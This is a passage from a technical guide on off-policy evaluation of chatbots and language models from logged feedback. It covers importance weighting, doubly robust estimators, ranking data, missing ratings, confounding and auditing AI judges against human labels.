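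To calculate an approximate 95% confidence interval, the developer can find the variance of the records' contributions within each log, add these variances in the right proportions to get the standard error, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Kallus and colleagues' results justify this for large samples when the weights have an upper limit and the reward model or combining weights converge as data accumulate.

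The interval can be badly wrong in small samples. The first chatbot log contains no referrals 37% of the time, and the naive estimate is then 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.48, although the true value is 0.9. A narrow interval is therefore reassuring only if the average weight and the largest weights also look reasonable.

### When to report that no estimate is possible

When the target policy often takes actions that no logging policy could take, the developer can report a range for its value, rather than a single estimate, if the reward has known limits. Suppose 20% of the target policy's actions are nurse chats that never appear in the logs, and the remaining actions contribute 0.58 to its value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the nurse chats could add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the value lies between 0.58 and 0.78, before allowing for sampling error. If the current policy's value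 is 0.50, that range is enough to show that the new policy is better. If the current policy's value is 0.70, it falls inside the range, and the developer can't tell from the logs which policy is better.

It is less clear whether to report an estimate when overlap exists but is very thin. No single cutoff for the effective sample size suits every decision, because detecting a gain of 20 percentage points takes far fewer records than detecting a gain of 2. A sensible approach is to set the required precision in advance and withhold the estimate if the effective sample size is too small to reach it, if removing a few records would change the decision, or if estimates from different logs conflict for no known reason.

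In any of these cases, the developer can run a small live trial, with a pharmacist checking the chatbot's replies before users see them. The developer can then add the trial's records to the old logs, treating the trial's policy as one more logging policy. Because that policy resembles the target policy, even a few hundred records can sharply reduce the largest balanced weights.

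## Evaluating language models from logged human feedback

A chatbot that either answers or refers the user elsewhere has only two actions. When the action is the text of the answer, its importance weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between policies compound. For a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, if the target policy makes each token 5% more likely than the logging policy did, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less likely.

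When answers are long, a few logged records can determine most of the estimate. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens, and the ratio of each token's probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other tokens. The average squared weight is 1.04^200, or about 2,500, so 10,000 logged answers are about as informative as four answers from the target policy. If the answers were only 20 tokens long, 10,000 of them would be about as informative as 4,600 from the target policy.

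Real policies can differ far more than this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first attempts at competition mathematics problems with its second attempts, made after receiving feedback. The natural log of the weight averaged 0.13 per token but 142 for a whole answer, and a log of 142 corresponds to a weight of about 5 × 10^61.

### Shrinking the weights

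The common remedies replace the 17,000 with something smaller and accept some bias in exchange.

| Remedy | What happens to the weight of 17,000 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the weight at 200 | 200 | Undercounts the answers the target policy favours most |
| Mix 10% of the target policy into the denominator | 10 | The same, applied gradually |
| Take the average ratio per token | 1.05 | Ignores how length compounds the difference |
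| Use 1 + log(weight) | 10.8 | Understates the value, often badly |
| Weight each token separately | 1.05 at each token | Leaves the preceding text uncorrected |

Ackermann and colleagues describe the mixture remedy, which resembles the balanced estimator. The balanced estimator is unbiased because every policy in its denominator generated some of the logged records. The mixture remedy's denominator includes the target policy, which generated none, so the cancellation that removes bias from the balanced estimator fails.

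Averaging over tokens gives a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer the same weight if their tokens are equally affected, although the true weights are 2.7 and 17,000. *VESPO* (2026) identifies this as a length-dependent bias. The logarithm comes from *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to train models that ask clarifying questions. Since a positive number is never smaller than 1 plus its logarithm, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value when rewards can't be negative. The bound is exact only if the two policies are identical.

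Token-by-token weights are common in training, where PPO and GRPO clip them. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that these weights don't correct for how likely each policy was to produce the preceding text. Suppose a logged answer opens with "That's fine", which the target policy would almost never write. Token weights correct the choice of each next word after that opening, but the estimate is still based on answers that begin that way. The error grows as the logging and target policies diverge over the whole answer.

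Another approach gives one weight to a group of similar answers. If the target policy advises seeing a pharmacist 60% of the time and the logging policy did so 20% of the time, every such answer gets a weight of 3, however unusual its wording. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) describes a smoother version for short generated sentences, which measures similarity with sentence embeddings and caps the ratios at 200. Grouping can bias the estimate because answers within a group differ. Suppose half of the logged pharmacist answers name the warning signs and please 90% of users, while the rest please 50%. If the target policy always names the signs, its pharmacist answers will please 90% of users, but the group estimate is 70%.

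Sometimes the developer can avoid the problem by redefining the action. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), the policy picks a prompt for a frozen language model, so the action can come from a short list even though the output is free text.

The remaining remedy is a reward model, used alone or as the regression part of a doubly robust estimator. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) describes the trade-off, when there are very many actions, between reward models, which extrapolate badly to actions that the log rarely contains, and inverse-propensity weights, which have very high variance for those actions. A doubly robust estimator doesn't remove this difficulty because it still needs overlap.

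### Stable weights can still give useless estimates

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The four target policies were an identical copy of it, a larger Llama model, the same model with a different system prompt, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The study treated GPT-5's scores as ground truth.

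For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, raw weights gave effective sample sizes below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised them to between 82% and 95%, but the estimates then ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about chance level. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, and equal weights return the logging policy's average no matter which policy the developer is evaluating.

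Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage. They measure coverage as the share of logged answers whose per-token probability falls within the range that includes the most typical 90% of the target policy's own answers. This share was between 19% and 49% for the three policies, and they advise against using weights when it is below 70%.

Faulty probabilities also contributed. The identical copy should have had a weight of 1 on every record, but its effective sample size was only 26%. Likely causes include mismatched tokens and inconsistencies in the service that recomputed the probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well weighting would work with accurate probabilities. Developers are more likely to have accurate probabilities if they store them when the model writes each answer.

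Generating new answers worked much better than reweighting old ones. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored new answers from every policy, and a calibration step converted its scores to GPT-5's scale using GPT-5's scores for a subset. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. Without calibration, the cheap judge still ordered 91% correctly, but its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Generating text with a language model usually costs less than judging it well, so it makes little sense to reweight old answers to avoid generating new ones.

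### Estimating from rankings

The estimators described so far need a reward for each answer, but many logs contain only rankings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's value for such logs. The policy ranks K answers, a person reorders them, and the policy's value is the probability that both put the same answer first. The paper models the person's choice with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers by making the chance that an answer comes first proportional to the exponential of its score.

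The direct method fits these scores to the log and predicts how often the new policy's first answer would win. Inverse-propensity weighting instead weights each logged match by the probability of the whole ordered list under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one.

Bhargava and colleagues improve on this by ignoring the logged order. If people's choices depend only on which answers they see, the log already shows which answer they chose from each set, and the developer can calculate how often the new policy would have put that answer first.

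In the ibuprofen example, people prefer the cautious answer to the short one 75% of the time. The logging policy lists the cautious answer first 25% of the time and the target policy does so 75% of the time. The target policy's value, the probability that its first-listed answer wins, is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Ordinary weighting assigns 3 when the cautious answer is listed first and wins, one third when the short answer is listed first and wins, and 0 otherwise. The set method assigns 0.75 whenever the cautious answer wins and 0.25 whenever the short one does. Both methods average 0.625, but their variances are 1.32 and 0.047, so ordinary weighting needs about 28 times as many records for the same precision.

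When there are more possible answers than the person sees, the set method still needs a weight for how likely each policy was to show that set. A doubly robust version also uses the fitted scores. In simulations with seven possible answers, this version was consistently among the best at ranking policies, and it was less affected by errors in the reward model than the direct method was.

The team also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt from various models. They treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. The set method was the most accurate for lists of more than two answers. For pairs, the direct method did well because the best two answers were usually so close that a constant guess of 50% was nearly right.

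This test avoids the problem of long texts by rescaling each policy's probabilities to add up to one over the seven stored answers. It therefore evaluates how Llama 3 would choose among those seven, and the answers Llama 3 would write itself may be better or worse than all of them. The set method also fails if people favour whichever answer appears first, which is another reason to record the order in which answers appear on screen.

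### Protection against one wrong model

A developer may not know the logging probabilities, for example when a public dataset contains answers from many unnamed models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often people would prefer the target policy's answer to the logging policy's. The method needs a preference model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and an estimate of the logging policy, which a developer can get by fine-tuning a model on the logged answers.

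For each logged pair, the preference model first predicts how often a fresh answer from the target policy would beat the two logged answers. The method then adds a correction:

½ × (w₁ − w₂) × (Z − ĝ)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the importance weights of the two answers, Z is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and ĝ is the model's predicted probability that Z is 1.

Suppose the preference model predicts 50% for every ibuprofen comparison, so its uncorrected estimate is 0.5. When a pair contains one answer of each kind, the weights are 3 and 1/3 and the cautious answer wins 75% of the time, so the correction averages ½ × 2.67 × 0.25 = 0.33. These pairs make up 37.5% of the log, and the others need no correction. The estimate therefore rises by 0.125 to 0.625, which is the correct value.

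Xu and colleagues prove that this estimator, like the earlier one, is doubly robust. It tolerates errors in either the preference model or the estimated logging policy, but not both. Neither estimator can make up for answers missing from the log.

One test used generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge and a true preference rate of 68.1%. The preference model was replaced with random numbers, the logging policy with a model that had never been fine-tuned, or both. When both were replaced, the error was large and barely fell beyond 800 pairs. When only one was replaced, the error fell substantially as the data grew, and when neither was replaced, it was close to zero by 1,500 pairs.

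The team also trained policies to maximise the estimate. On summarisation, these policies beat those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogue, using a general preference model gave the best policy on prompts like those in training, but using a Bradley–Terry model only matched DPO. The film-review test is better evidence for the estimator than these win rates, because GPT-4o judged the comparisons and the training code caps the weights, a step the theory doesn't cover.

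### Users who never rate an answer

Most users don't rate answers, and those who do may differ from the rest. If a policy pleases 80% of users, but displeased users are five times as likely to respond, only about 44% of the ratings would be expected to be positive.

| | Pleased | Displeased | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share who respond | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Ratings received | 16 | 20 | 36 |
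| Ratings divided by response rate | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The dashboard shows 16 approvals out of 36 responses, or 44%. Dividing the number of approvals and the number of disapprovals by their respective response rates recovers the actual approval rate of 80%. Dividing by a logging probability corrects in the same way for actions that the old policy rarely took.

The log doesn't contain those response rates. The same 36 ratings would result if the policy pleased 50% of users, with response rates of 3.2% among pleased users and 4% among the others, or if it pleased only 20%, with rates of 8% and 2.5%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) states that, in general, the log supplies two equations for three unknowns, so more ratings of the same kind can't determine the share of users the policy pleased.

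The usual reweighting method estimates response rates from something recorded for all users, such as the topic. It assumes that pleased and displeased users with the same topic are equally likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated a case where displeased users could be up to ten times more likely to respond. True approval was 62%, but the plain average was 26%, and reweighting by topic raised the estimate to only 38%.

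Adding rough assumptions about how often each kind of user responds gave an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The estimate depended heavily on these assumptions, which centred the response rate for pleased users on 7%, exactly the average rate in the simulator. With the difference between pleased and displeased users removed, the method was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5.

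A developer can't assume which direction the bias runs. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) reports that people with extreme experiences, good or bad, are more likely to leave ratings. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) reports that, in a customer chat service, customers who gave no rating probably had worse experiences than those who did.

The bias matters less for comparing two policies if response rates depend only on whether the user is pleased. With the rates in the table, a second policy that pleases 85% of users would show 53% approval against 44%, which exaggerates the gain but ranks the policies correctly. But the new policy may change who responds. If it ends answers with "Glad I could help!" and pleased users respond 4% of the time instead of 2%, approval rises from 44% to 62% even though the share of pleased users is the same.

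The best remedy is to collect judgements on a random sample of conversations, including unrated ones. With 400 judgements and true approval of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points. Asking a random sample of users is less reliable, because some will decline. *USM* (2024), a paper about surveys in a recommendation feed, calls this response bias. Paid raters will judge every conversation they receive, but they may not know whether the answer solved the user's problem.

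### Policies that served different people

Ratings can also be misleading when policies served different users. For example, policy A might get lower ratings than policy B only because A mostly served experts, who are hard to please, while B mostly served beginners.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pleased | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Beginners pleased | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
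| All users pleased | 63% | 77% |

Policy B looks 14 points better overall, although policy A is 10 points better within each group. This is called *confounding*, because a user's group affects both which policy they get and how they rate it. It can easily arise in a product that offers its newest model to paying customers or sends hard questions to a larger model.

If the log records each user's level of expertise, the developer can calculate approval within each group and weight the groups by their share of the intended audience. For an audience split equally, approval is 75% for A and 65% for B. This estimate is less precise because B served only 100 experts. The difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 1.9 if each policy had served 500 users from each group.

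This works only for differences that the log records, and only if each policy served some users of every kind, as with the overlap condition. The context must also come from before the answer. Adjusting for conversation length, for example, could hide a real improvement if the better policy solves problems in fewer messages.

Randomly assigning users to policies makes the groups of users similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded. It doesn't remove the bias from missing ratings, because the two policies can still prompt different kinds of users to leave ratings.

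### Scoring a policy with its own reward model

Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates, so that model will overrate the finished policy. If the model's errors are independent of true quality and have the same variance, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations of true quality, but raises average quality by only 1.25. Using the same model to evaluate the policy on new prompts doesn't help, because it makes the same kind of error there.

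A second reward model with independent errors would give the correct estimate of 1.25 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, the average estimate would be about 1.9. As with ensembles, a separate reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, so it needs to be trained on different judgements and preferably from a different base model.

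An AI judge has a similar problem when it scores its own answers. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o mini judge code it had written, using unit tests as the ground truth. Even after calibration, its scores were 6.5 points too high on a 100-point scale.

They recommend checking a judge by collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels on each new policy's answers and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In the Arena experiment, this check showed that the judge overrated the unhelpful policy by 31 points. Smaller biases are harder to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, 50 labels give an interval of about ±8 points for the average error, so the check would often miss a bias like the one in the code test. It could also miss errors that cancel out across topics, so the developer should again check each topic separately. In a real project, the trusted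 labels should come from people, since GPT-5 may share some of the smaller judge's preferences.

Human raters can evaluate a language model independently of its reward model, provided that they didn't supply the reward model's training data. A randomised live test uses real users and shows what they do next, but its measure of success must also be independent of the reward model. Thumbs ratings did not meet this condition in the GPT-4o update.

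### When to buy new judgements

A developer can decide whether the logs are enough in this order:

1. **Set the precision and the judges.** Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision and the people whose judgement counts. If those people rated none of the logged answers, buy judgements from them.
2. **Check who received each policy and who rated it.** The logs can support a comparison if assignment was random, or if they record the reasons for it and each policy served every important group. If most ratings are missing and the response rates are unknown, buy judgements on a random sample of conversations.
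3. **Use weights for short lists of actions.** When the new policy only chooses a prompt, a tool or a model, logged weights may be enough. Apply the earlier checks on effective sample size, average weight and largest weights, and stop here if the interval is narrow enough.
4. **Generate new answers for long text.** Use weights only if the new policy is nearly a copy of an old one. The 70% coverage threshold is a rough guide, because Landesberg and Narayan set it for about 5,000 records and a difference of 2 points. Otherwise, score fresh answers with a calibrated judge that played no part in training.
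5. **Audit that judge with people.** Start with 50 to 200 human judgements per policy. If the judge's error could change the decision, rely on blind human comparisons instead. Narrowing the interval from the earlier ±5 points to ±2 takes about 2,400 comparisons instead of 400.
6. **Run a randomised live test if the decision depends on what users do later.** Raters can tell whether advice about ibuprofen is correct and clear, but only a live test can show whether users go on to ask a pharmacist.
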